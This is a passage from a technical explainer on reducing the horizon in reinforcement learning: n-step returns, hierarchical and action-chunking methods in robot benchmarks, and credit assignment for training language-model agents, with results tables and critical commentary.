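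2. The target for cell 99 is the estimate for cell 100, so its own estimate is 1.02.
3. The error grows by 0.01 with each further cell, and the estimate for cell 1 is 2.00, twice the true value.

Each estimate is still within 0.01 of its target, so the training error does not reveal the problem. With ten-step returns, the estimates for the last ten cells come directly from the reward, and it takes only nine more backups to reach cell 1, so the estimate for cell 1 is 1.10.

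Errors with random signs would partly cancel, but Q-learning backs up the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. If every backup adds an error e, discounting limits the total error in a distant state to e/(1 − γ) for one-step backups and e/(1 − γⁿ) for n-step backups. With γ = 0.999, as in the robot tasks, the limits are 1,000e for one-step backups and about 20e for 50-step backups.

To test this, Park and colleagues used a "combination lock", a longer version of the resetting chain, with 256 to 4,096 states. Each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting, so a state's true value was minus the number of steps left. The data covered all states evenly, so gaps in the data could not explain any failure.

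As the locks grew longer, the success rate of a one-step deep Q-network fell faster than that of a 64-step version. The two learners had similar errors relative to their training targets, but the one-step learner's errors relative to the true values were much larger and grew with distance from the end. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower updates to the targets brought little or no improvement.

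Small errors matter a lot in this task. In the first state of the longest lock, the right action leaves about 4,095 steps to go and the wrong one leaves 4,096, so an error of one step can reverse the choice.

The 64-step learner's training data made that choice easier, because each run contained either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones. Its target for a wrong action therefore included 64 wasted steps instead of one. This may account for part of its higher success rate, but it does not explain why the one-step learner's values became less accurate further from the end.

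### Value horizon and policy horizon

Park and colleagues distinguish two horizons that a designer can shorten. The value horizon is the number of backups a reward must pass through to reach an early state. The policy horizon is how far ahead the goal lies when the policy chooses an action.

A long policy horizon can cause trouble even if all the values are correct. A flat policy for the giant maze must choose the right joint movements now for a goal thousands of steps away, and that choice depends on the layout of the whole maze. With two levels, a higher policy only has to choose a position about 50 steps ahead, and a lower policy only has to find the movements that lead there.

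N-step returns shorten the value horizon but leave the policy flat. Hierarchical flow BC shortens only the policy horizon. Both its levels imitate the data, and it learns no values. HIQL also has two levels, but it chooses subgoals using values learned with one-step backups.

SHARSA, which Park and colleagues introduced, shortens both horizons:

1. The higher level learns by imitation to propose positions that the recorded robot reached 25 or 50 steps later.
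2. A value network learns how good each proposal is from returns over the same number of steps. It estimates the value of the recorded behaviour and does not take a maximum over actions.
3. When the agent acts, the higher level draws 32 proposals and picks the one with the highest value.
4. The lower level imitates the recorded action that led towards such a position.

A variant called double SHARSA also draws several primitive actions and picks the one with the highest value. In the published pseudocode, both versions choose a new subgoal before every primitive action, so the longer timescale affects only what the networks learn.

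The table shows success rates in percent after training on a billion steps, or on 100 million for the maze.

| Method | Steps per backup | Policy | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow BC | no values | flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Hierarchical flow BC | no values | two levels | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| SAC+BC | 1 | flat | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| n-step SAC+BC | 25 or 50 | flat | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
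| HIQL | 1 | two levels | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | 25 or 50 | two levels | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 25 or 50 | two levels | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

SAC+BC and its n-step version give the cleanest comparison because they use the same network and objective and differ only in the length of the return. Without any hierarchy, longer returns raised success by 20 to 55 percentage points in the puzzles and the maze, but they made no difference in the cubes.

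On the cube task, the gain came from using a two-level policy. Hierarchical flow BC, which learns no values, succeeded in 27% of attempts, slightly more than SHARSA. With a smaller dataset of 100 million steps, SHARSA had led 36% to 26%, so its performance on this task fell as the dataset grew.

HIQL's result in the maze suggests that a two-level policy can also make better use of inaccurate values. IQL, a related flat method that also uses one-step backups, scored only 17% there. Neighbouring states differ in value by only about one step of progress, so a small error can hide the difference. States 50 steps apart differ by far more, so the same error is less likely to lead to a bad choice of subgoal.

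Park and colleagues conclude that only SHARSA and its variant made non-trivial progress on all four tasks, which is true only if HIQL's 10% on the puzzles counts as trivial. No method mastered all four. With a billion steps, SHARSA reached the first of the five cube goals 99% of the time and each of the other four at most 6% of the time. No method ever solved the fifth goal of the 24-button puzzle.

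SHARSA's lead over n-step SAC+BC on the puzzles may not come from its hierarchy. The two methods also differ in how they learn values and how they turn values into actions, and either difference could account for the gap.

### When short segments hide the best policy

Shorter horizons can also lead an agent to the wrong policy. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives three small tasks in which a learner that sees only fixed-length segments cannot find the best policy, however much data it has.

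In one of these tasks, the agent walks down a corridor and can take a coin worth 1 in each cell. If it takes any coin, it falls into a trap at the end. Suppose there are 11 coins and the trap gives a reward of −20. Taking every coin gives a total of −9, and taking none gives 0. A learner that compares policies only by their first 11 rewards scores these two policies 11 and 0, so it learns to take every coin.

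This example assumes that the learner ignores everything after the segment. N-step returns and SHARSA add an estimate of what follows, so the trap's effect can reach the estimates for earlier segments. This works only if the state shows whether the agent has already taken a coin. Otherwise, the estimate for the end of the corridor is the same whether or not the agent has taken one.

In the other two tasks, the segments start after the decisive choice, and nothing the learner observes reveals which choice the agent made. A learner therefore cannot identify the best policy from short segments when a choice and its consequence never appear in the same segment and no state information or value estimate connects them. The robot results are consistent with this limit, because the state in those tasks included the positions of the cubes and the settings of the buttons.

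Park and colleagues acknowledge that the robot results depend on a different assumption, that the recorded behaviour within each short segment is nearly optimal. N-step returns and SHARSA both rely on this, so mistakes in the data bias their value estimates.

### Valuing whole sequences of actions

Action chunking avoids that problem by giving a value to a whole sequence of actions. A chunk is a short run of primitive actions that the agent carries out without looking at the state in between. It is a macro-action, except that the policy composes a new sequence each time instead of picking one from a fixed list. Roboticists first used chunks to imitate human demonstrations, and Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, combined them with Q-learning. Their method, Q-chunking, uses this target for a chunk of h actions:

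Q(s, a₁ … aₕ) ← r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰQ(sₕ, next chunk)

The right-hand side has the same form as an h-step return, but the left-hand side is the value of the whole sequence of h actions. Suppose a recorded agent in the corridor moves right and then turns back. A two-step return lowers the value of moving right, whereas Q-chunking lowers only the value of "right, then left". Q-chunking still moves value back h steps per backup, as an h-step return does.

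Li and colleagues trained agents on fixed data for a million updates, then let them act and learn for another million steps. They used chunks of five actions on 25 robot-arm tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent for two ways of choosing actions: picking the best of several samples from an imitation policy, and FQL, which trains a separate policy to maximise value while staying close to the data.

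| Backup | Best of several: offline | Best of several: after acting | FQL: offline | FQL: after acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 51 | 63 | 37 | 58 |
| n-step | 25 | 50 | 27 | 57 |
| Q-chunking | 52 | 86 | 38 | 86 |

Chunks raised scores by only one percentage point on fixed data, and by much more once the agent could act. On a three-cube task, the robot's hand paused less and covered more ground with chunks, so much of the benefit probably came from exploration. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Q-chunking with both better exploration and better value learning, but the offline scores show little sign of better value learning at this chunk length.

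With longer chunks, each backup carries value across more time steps, but the chunks are harder to use. On the three-cube tasks, final performance improved as chunks grew to ten actions, then declined as they grew longer, and agents with chunks of 50 never succeeded. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent reacted too slowly or that the policy could not learn to produce such long sequences.

*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) supports the view that the policy was the weak point. It studies a contrastive method, which learns what states tend to follow each action. Agents with chunks of 30 or 50 actions had success rates near zero. When the researchers used the same long-chunk values to train a second network for chunks of five, success rose to about 50%. The long-chunk values contained useful information that the original policy could not use.

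Chunks can also mislead a learner, because the recorded agent could see what was happening as it acted. Suppose a robot's grip on a cup holds half the time. The recorded robot lifts the cup if the grip holds and grips again if it does not. The sequence "grip, lift" then appears only in successful attempts, so Q-chunking learns that it always works. An agent that carries out the sequence without checking its grip will fail half the time.

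Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, worked out when chunks are nevertheless better than n-step returns. Let ε measure how much the outcomes change when an agent repeats the recorded actions without looking. Suppose that after any recorded action, following the data for n steps costs at least δ compared with acting optimally. With rewards between 0 and 1 and chunks of n actions, chunks are provably better if

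δ > 3ε / (1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent must lose more than 3 units of reward over n steps because of the data. Chunks therefore suit poor data from a robot that seldom reacted to surprises. The proof compares the chunked policy's true value with the n-step learner's own estimate, which may be lower than the value that learner would actually achieve.

### Long backups with a flat policy

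The same paper introduces a method, also called Decoupled Q-chunking, that uses long chunks for learning values and short ones for acting. One network estimates the value of sequences of up to 25 actions. A second estimates the value of only the first one or five actions of each sequence, and its training favours the best recorded continuations. The agent uses the second network to choose its next actions, so value can move back 25 steps per backup while the agent looks at the state much more often.

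Li and colleagues compared this method with SHARSA and with learners that evaluate and choose one primitive action at a time. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Flat, one-step | Flat, n-step | Q-chunking | Decoupled | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 47 | 93 | 20 | 98 | 83 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 27 | 35 | 92 | 64 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 9 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
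| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19 | 93 | 20 | 96 | 1 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 19 | 91 | 28 | 83 | 64 |
| Giant maze | 0 | 95 | 48 | 92 | 19 |

The two flat learners differ only in the length of their returns, and the longer returns raised success in the maze from 0% to 95%. The flat n-step learner beat SHARSA on four of the six tasks. On the 24-button puzzle it reached 91%, compared with 72% for double SHARSA in the earlier study, with the same number of recorded steps. If the five test goals were the same, the flat learner must have solved the one that no method in that study solved.

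SHARSA's 1% on the 20-button puzzle is far below its earlier 96%, probably because it was trained on less data. When Park and colleagues trained it on a million steps, it scored 0% on the puzzle and 24% on the maze, close to the 1% and 19% here. Li and colleagues also tuned their own method and the flat learners for each task but kept SHARSA's published settings, which may explain some of its deficit.

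The flat n-step learner did worse than SHARSA with four and eight cubes, as flat methods had in Jeon and Lee's comparison. Decoupled Q-chunking beat SHARSA with four cubes and matched it with eight. It has no higher level that sets subgoals, so this performance does not require an explicit hierarchy. But it evaluates long sequences of actions, so it is not fully flat either.

Such sequences may help for reasons besides requiring fewer bootstrapped backups. The contrastive method in *Three Steps at a Time* does not bootstrap, yet a policy that chose one primitive action at a time did better on all three datasets when its values came from a network trained on chunks.

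## Training language-model agents on long tasks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is a primitive action and the text so far is the state. Often the only reward is a score at the end, such as one based on whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, lists typical lengths for agent tasks. A turn is one response from the model, usually followed by a reply from its environment.

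| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household chores and shopping in text (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In the corridor, value moves back one cell per episode. If it moved back one token per episode in a software task, the task's score would take at least 100,000 episodes to reach the first token.

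### One score for every token

Policy-gradient methods avoid that delay by adjusting the policy directly. After an attempt, they make every token in it more likely if the score was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse:

change in parameters ∝ (R − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

R is the final score and b is the baseline, the method's estimate of that score. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make token aₜ more likely after the text sₜ.

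GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, runs several attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the baseline. If one of four attempts succeeds, every token in it gets credit of +0.75 and every token in the other three gets −0.25. Many versions also divide these values by the standard deviation of the scores. PPO usually adds a second network, called a critic, that estimates the expected score after each token, so different tokens in the same attempt can get different credit.

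With GRPO, the reward reaches the first token after a single successful attempt, but the update doesn't distinguish the tokens that mattered from the rest. Suppose an agent makes 100 choices between two actions, and only the first determines whether it succeeds. The agent starts by choosing at random, so the baseline b is 0.5. Each choice has its own parameter, and the gradient term for that parameter is +0.5 if the agent took one action and −0.5 if it took the other.

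Every parameter then changes by 0.25 after each attempt. The change for the decisive choice is always in the right direction, because a success reinforces the right action and a failure discourages the wrong one. The changes for the other 99 choices are in random directions. Averaged over N attempts, the useful change stays at 0.25, while each random change shrinks to about 0.25/√N. The random changes, taken together as one vector, are no longer than the useful one only after 99 attempts, or 999 if there are 1,000 choices.

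The random changes do no harm in this example because the other choices are irrelevant and have their own parameters. The agent learns the decisive choice as fast with a thousand other choices as with ten. In a language model, however, all choices share the same parameters, so a random change from one token can also disturb the decisive choice.

### Why noise often grows with length

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) shows that the noise in the gradient grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the average squared length of each step's gradient term stays below a fixed limit. Each term averages zero given the text before it, because raising the probability of some tokens lowers that of others. The products of different terms therefore also average zero, so the average squared length of the sum grows at most in proportion to the number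 of terms.

The number of attempts in each training batch may therefore need to grow in proportion to the length of the task, assuming the true gradient doesn't shrink as tasks get longer. If it did shrink, the bound would grow faster. In the paper's control tasks, the true gradient grew with length.

Too much noise can ruin a training run. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the accumulation of noise to a random walk and shows a run in which high variance caused a sudden surge in gradient size and then collapse. The run used a group's average score as its baseline, as GRPO does.

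The noise depends on how sure the agent is of each choice, as well as on the number of choices. In the example above, the average squared gradient term for a choice is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the actions. This is 0.25 for an even choice but only about 0.01 when the agent is 99% sure, so about 2,500 nearly certain choices add as much noise as 100 even ones. Rare actions can instead increase the noise, because they can produce extremely large gradients (*From Outcomes to Actions*, 2026).

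Zhang warns that the variance has no "universal horizon-only multiplier", because it also depends on the baseline, how the gradient terms vary together and which attempts the policy produces. Earlier in the same survey, however, Zhang states that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. The example of the decisive choice supports the warning, since the update for that choice was equally clear at any length.

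*SocialRL* (2026) finds that variance grows with the number of turns in a dialogue if the average noise per turn stays above some fixed level, but GRPO's disadvantage relative to PPO can grow, stay constant or shrink. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) avoids the sum over actions by randomly changing the model's parameters and comparing the resulting scores. The paper notes that long tasks can still be harder for this method because successes may become rarer.

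### Credit for individual turns

One remedy is to assign credit to each turn while keeping the policy flat, so that it still chooses one token at a time. A critic can do this with one-step backups from turn to turn, because a task takes far fewer turns than tokens. In one software set-up that Zhang describes, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

GiGPO, the method of *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), needs no critic. It looks for states that recur across several attempts at the same task and compares what happened after each action taken there. The credit for a turn is the sum of two parts:

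credit = (attempt's score − group average) + ω × (return from this turn − average return from the same state)

The setting ω controls the weight of the second part. Suppose four of eight attempts reach the kitchen. Two of them open the fridge and succeed, and the other two leave and fail. The four that never reach the kitchen also fail. Without discounting, the average return from the kitchen is 0.5, so the second part is +0.5 for opening the fridge and −0.5 for leaving. If every attempt that reaches a later state succeeds, the second part is zero for actions in that state, because they made no difference.

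This comparison can mislead when the description of a state leaves something out. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) notes that agents with the same state summary can have different work left to do. For example, two agents may be standing at the same fridge, but only one has washed the apple it needs to put inside.

*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces EFCA, a method that multiplies the return from each turn by a weight based on the environment's replies. A reply such as "You open the drawer" raises the weight, while "Nothing happens" or a run of turns without progress lowers it. If a failed attempt has a return of zero, weighting leaves it at zero, so the method mainly redistributes credit within successful attempts. It also needs a list of good and bad phrases for each environment.

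The table gives success rates, in percent, from Huo and colleagues for language models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. ALFWorld has household tasks described in text, with at most 50 steps each. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a suitable product.

| Task and model size | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO | EFCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 54.4 | 77.9 | 90.9 | 95.3 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 80.4 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 96.0 |
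| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 51.5 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 68.7 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 78.9 |

GiGPO improved on GRPO by 11 to 13 percentage points in ALFWorld but by only two to three in WebShop. PPO did worst, although its critic gives each token separate credit, so finer credit does not help if the estimates are poor. Huo and colleagues took the results for the other methods from an earlier paper, so small differences in the table mean little. They also list identical figures for another method, HGPO, at both model sizes, which is probably a copying error.

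*GAGPO* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison because it kept every GiGPO setting except the method of assigning credit. On ALFWorld, its credits varied less than GiGPO's and its gradients were smoother.

### Groups of tokens as macro-actions

Another remedy treats several tokens as one action during learning. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, tried this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the final score comes from a reward model that predicts which responses people would prefer. They cut each finished response into groups of tokens, for example five at a time. The probability of a group is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

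π(group) = π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(aₙ)

The probability of each token depends on the text before it. The critic estimates the expected score only at the boundaries between groups of tokens, and PPO gives all tokens in a group the same credit. The model still chooses one token at a time, so grouping changes how it learns but not how it explores.

In a test on summarising online posts, a 2-billion-parameter model trained with the new method needed about 1,700 updates to reach the score that it reached after 3,700 with ordinary PPO. By the end of training, it scored 1.41 on the reward model's scale with the new method and 0.84 with PPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.47 with the new method and 1.90 with PPO. Human judges preferred the new method's summaries 74% of the time for the smaller model and 69% for the larger one, but they compared only 50 pairs for each.

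The gain was less clear in dialogue, where human judges preferred the new method only 52% and 56% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 9.5% of 5,000 programming problems on the first attempt, up from 7.0% with PPO.

Chai and colleagues attribute the benefit to the shorter path, arguing that fewer actions reduce the variance of the gradient. Grouping alone cannot do this, because a group's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If every token gets the same credit, 20 groups of five tokens give exactly the same policy gradient as 100 single tokens. The benefit must come from better value estimates or from PPO's limits on how much a probability can change per update, which now apply to whole groups instead of single tokens.

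Their experiments with group length support this reading. On the summaries, the reward score was highest when the whole response formed one group, which gives every token the same credit, much as GRPO does. Cutting responses at grammatical boundaries did not produce higher reward scores than cutting them at fixed or random lengths. For summaries, dropping the token-by-token estimates seems to have helped more than finding meaningful units. However, when GPT-4 judged the summaries, groups of five gave the best compromise between relevance, coherence and consistency.

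### A controller inside the model

Neither of these remedies changes how the model explores. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, changed this by adding a higher level. They trained small models from scratch to predict an agent's next action and observation, just as a language model learns to predict the next token. The training recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the agents' goals.

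In one environment, an agent moved around a seven-by-seven grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. In the other, the simulated ant from the earlier experiments walked between four coloured areas. Every task was to visit certain colours in a given order. The agent received a reward of 1 only for completing the whole sequence, and entering the wrong colour ended the episode.

The researchers then looked for information about goals in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute from the input. A simple classifier could often identify the recorded agent's current subgoal from these numbers. The model had therefore learned something about long-lasting goals, although it predicted only one step ahead.

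These goals could also be used to steer the model. The controller changes the vector of activations e in the middle of the model by multiplying it by a matrix U and adding the result:

e ← e + Ue

Each matrix corresponded to one subgoal, and the model headed for that subgoal as long as the matrix stayed in place. By switching matrices in the right order, the researchers could make the model complete longer sequences than it had seen in training.

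At this stage they still needed labels for the subgoals. To remove that need, they froze the model and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to produce the matrices itself:

1. The metacontroller proposes a short code of eight numbers, which a decoder turns into a matrix U.
2. A switch with a value between 0 and 1 mixes the proposed code with the current one. Near 0 it keeps the current code, and near 1 it replaces it.
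3. Training rewards accurate predictions of the recorded actions and penalises codes that carry a lot of information.

During this training, the metacontroller received the whole recording, including later steps, because an agent's first few moves rarely reveal where it is going. The switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent changed its subgoal. So each code worked as an option, with the frozen model as its policy and the switch as its stopping rule. When the researchers instead trained the model and the metacontroller together, the switch usually changed only once, at the start.

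The last stage used reinforcement learning to train a new policy while everything else stayed frozen. The policy, which had no access to future information, chose a code and kept it until the switch signalled a change. Kobayashi and colleagues call this internal reinforcement learning.

The test tasks were longer than those in the recordings. In the grid, the agent had to visit 12 colours, grouped into six subgoals of two colours each, while the training tasks had three subgoals. The ant had to visit four colours instead of three. The training tasks contained none of the transitions between subgoals that the test tasks required.

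This made the test very hard for flat training, in which the researchers applied a method similar to GRPO to the pretrained model's primitive actions. At first the model succeeded about once in a million attempts, so it had almost no successes to learn from, and it still failed after a million episodes. A higher level that picked one of the four grid subgoals at random six times, and reached each one it picked, would succeed on average once in 4,096 attempts.

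Across 30 runs, internal reinforcement learning reached a high median success rate in both environments within a million episodes. Three other hierarchical methods failed. The first was CompILE, an earlier method that learns options from recordings. The second trained the metacontroller together with the model, and the third had the metacontroller choose a new code at every step.

The version with a new code at every step shows that better exploration was not enough, because it succeeded fairly often at the start but did not learn from its successes. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the gradient. When an agent learns from primitive actions, each action adds a noisy term, but a code that lasts for 50 steps adds only one. Grouping tokens does not have this advantage, because the model still makes a random choice for every token in the group.

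The mathematical argument covers the simplest case, with one code for the whole episode and one reward at the end. In that case, the noise grows with the number of values in the code but not with the number of steps. The method therefore depends on finding a small set of useful codes.

These results show that flat training can fail where a learned higher level succeeds, but the tasks suited the hierarchy well because the researchers built them from recurring subgoals. The metacontroller also needed clean recordings of nearly optimal behaviour, and the codes were imprecise. When the researchers inserted a code for a particular colour partway through a walk, the ant reached that colour 36% of the time, versus 23% without it. They have not yet tested the method on large language models.

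### Ready-made skills and adaptive timing

Evidence for language models comes from skills that people wrote by hand. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 short programs for NetHack, the dungeon game from the earlier experiments with SOL. The programs carry out tasks such as exploring a level, fighting a monster and picking up armour. The language model chooses which program to run, and the program then sends the keystrokes.

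The researchers trained two language models with PPO, using the change in game score as the reward. Depending on the setting, each model could choose only primitive actions, only skills, or both. The table shows the average deepest dungeon level reached before and after 264 updates, with three training runs per setting.

| Available actions | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 4 billion parameters |
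|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 1.08 → 1.46 | 1.17 → 1.54 |
| Both | 1.48 → 4.80 | 1.81 → 4.97 |
| Skills | 2.48 → 4.85 | 2.45 → 5.51 |

Compared with primitive actions alone, the average improvement was 7.2 times as large with skills and 8.6 times as large with both. But each agent made the same number of decisions per update, and a skill can run for many game steps, so the agents with skills probably saw much more of the game. The skills also gave them the programmers' knowledge of how to play. The experiment shows that good skills help when an agent can make only a limited number of decisions, but not how much of the gain comes from needing fewer decisions to reach a reward.

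Longer actions also give an agent fewer chances to notice mistakes. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide how often to look at its environment. The model proposes eight actions and chooses to carry out one, two, four or all eight before looking again. It can make only a limited number of these decisions per episode. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent might look again after a risky push into a corner but make several safe moves without looking.

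Across seven settings in puzzles and text-based tasks, the agent succeeded 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points more often when it chose how many actions to take before looking again than when it used the best fixed number. It also made fewer decisions. In Sokoban, where the gain in success was smallest, choosing adaptively also reduced the average number of moves from 40.4 to 30.1. The fixed schedules used the same trained model as the adaptive one, so a model trained for one fixed schedule might have narrowed the gap. The experiment measures the benefit of choosing when to look, but it doesn't test whether longer actions speed up learning.

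### Whether flat training is enough

Flat training already works on very long outputs. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with GRPO on whether its final answers were correct, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, according to Zhang. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn from a reward thousands of actions away without an explicit hierarchy.

Pretraining is a large part of the reason. If a task requires 100 correct choices and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds in 37% of attempts, so it has many successes to learn from. At 90%, it succeeds in about three of every 100,000 attempts. The flat model in Kobayashi's test was also pretrained, but on tasks that left it with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Pretraining removes the exploration problem only if the pretrained model can already solve the task occasionally.

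Reasoning in text may also partly serve as a higher level. A model can write "first find the bug, then write a test", and this plan stays in its context while it chooses thousands of further tokens. Training is still flat, because the plan's tokens get the same kind of credit as the rest. HICRA, a method in Zhang's survey, gives more credit to tokens that express planning and outperformed methods that treat all tokens alike. This suggests that planning tokens express decisions with longer-lasting effects.

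Good skills still helped a reasoning model play NetHack. Cupiał and colleagues also tested GPT-5, a model from 2025, with reasoning switched on and no further training. It reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and 3% with primitive actions. Newer models may do better, and software agents seldom have to choose among such fine-grained actions because their tools already provide long ones, such as a single command that runs an entire test suite.

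The success of commercial agents is weaker evidence than the success of DeepSeek-R1, because the companies behind the leading agents do not publish full details of their training. Outsiders cannot tell how these companies assign credit across turns, how many attempts the agents needed, or whether training used separate higher-level policies.
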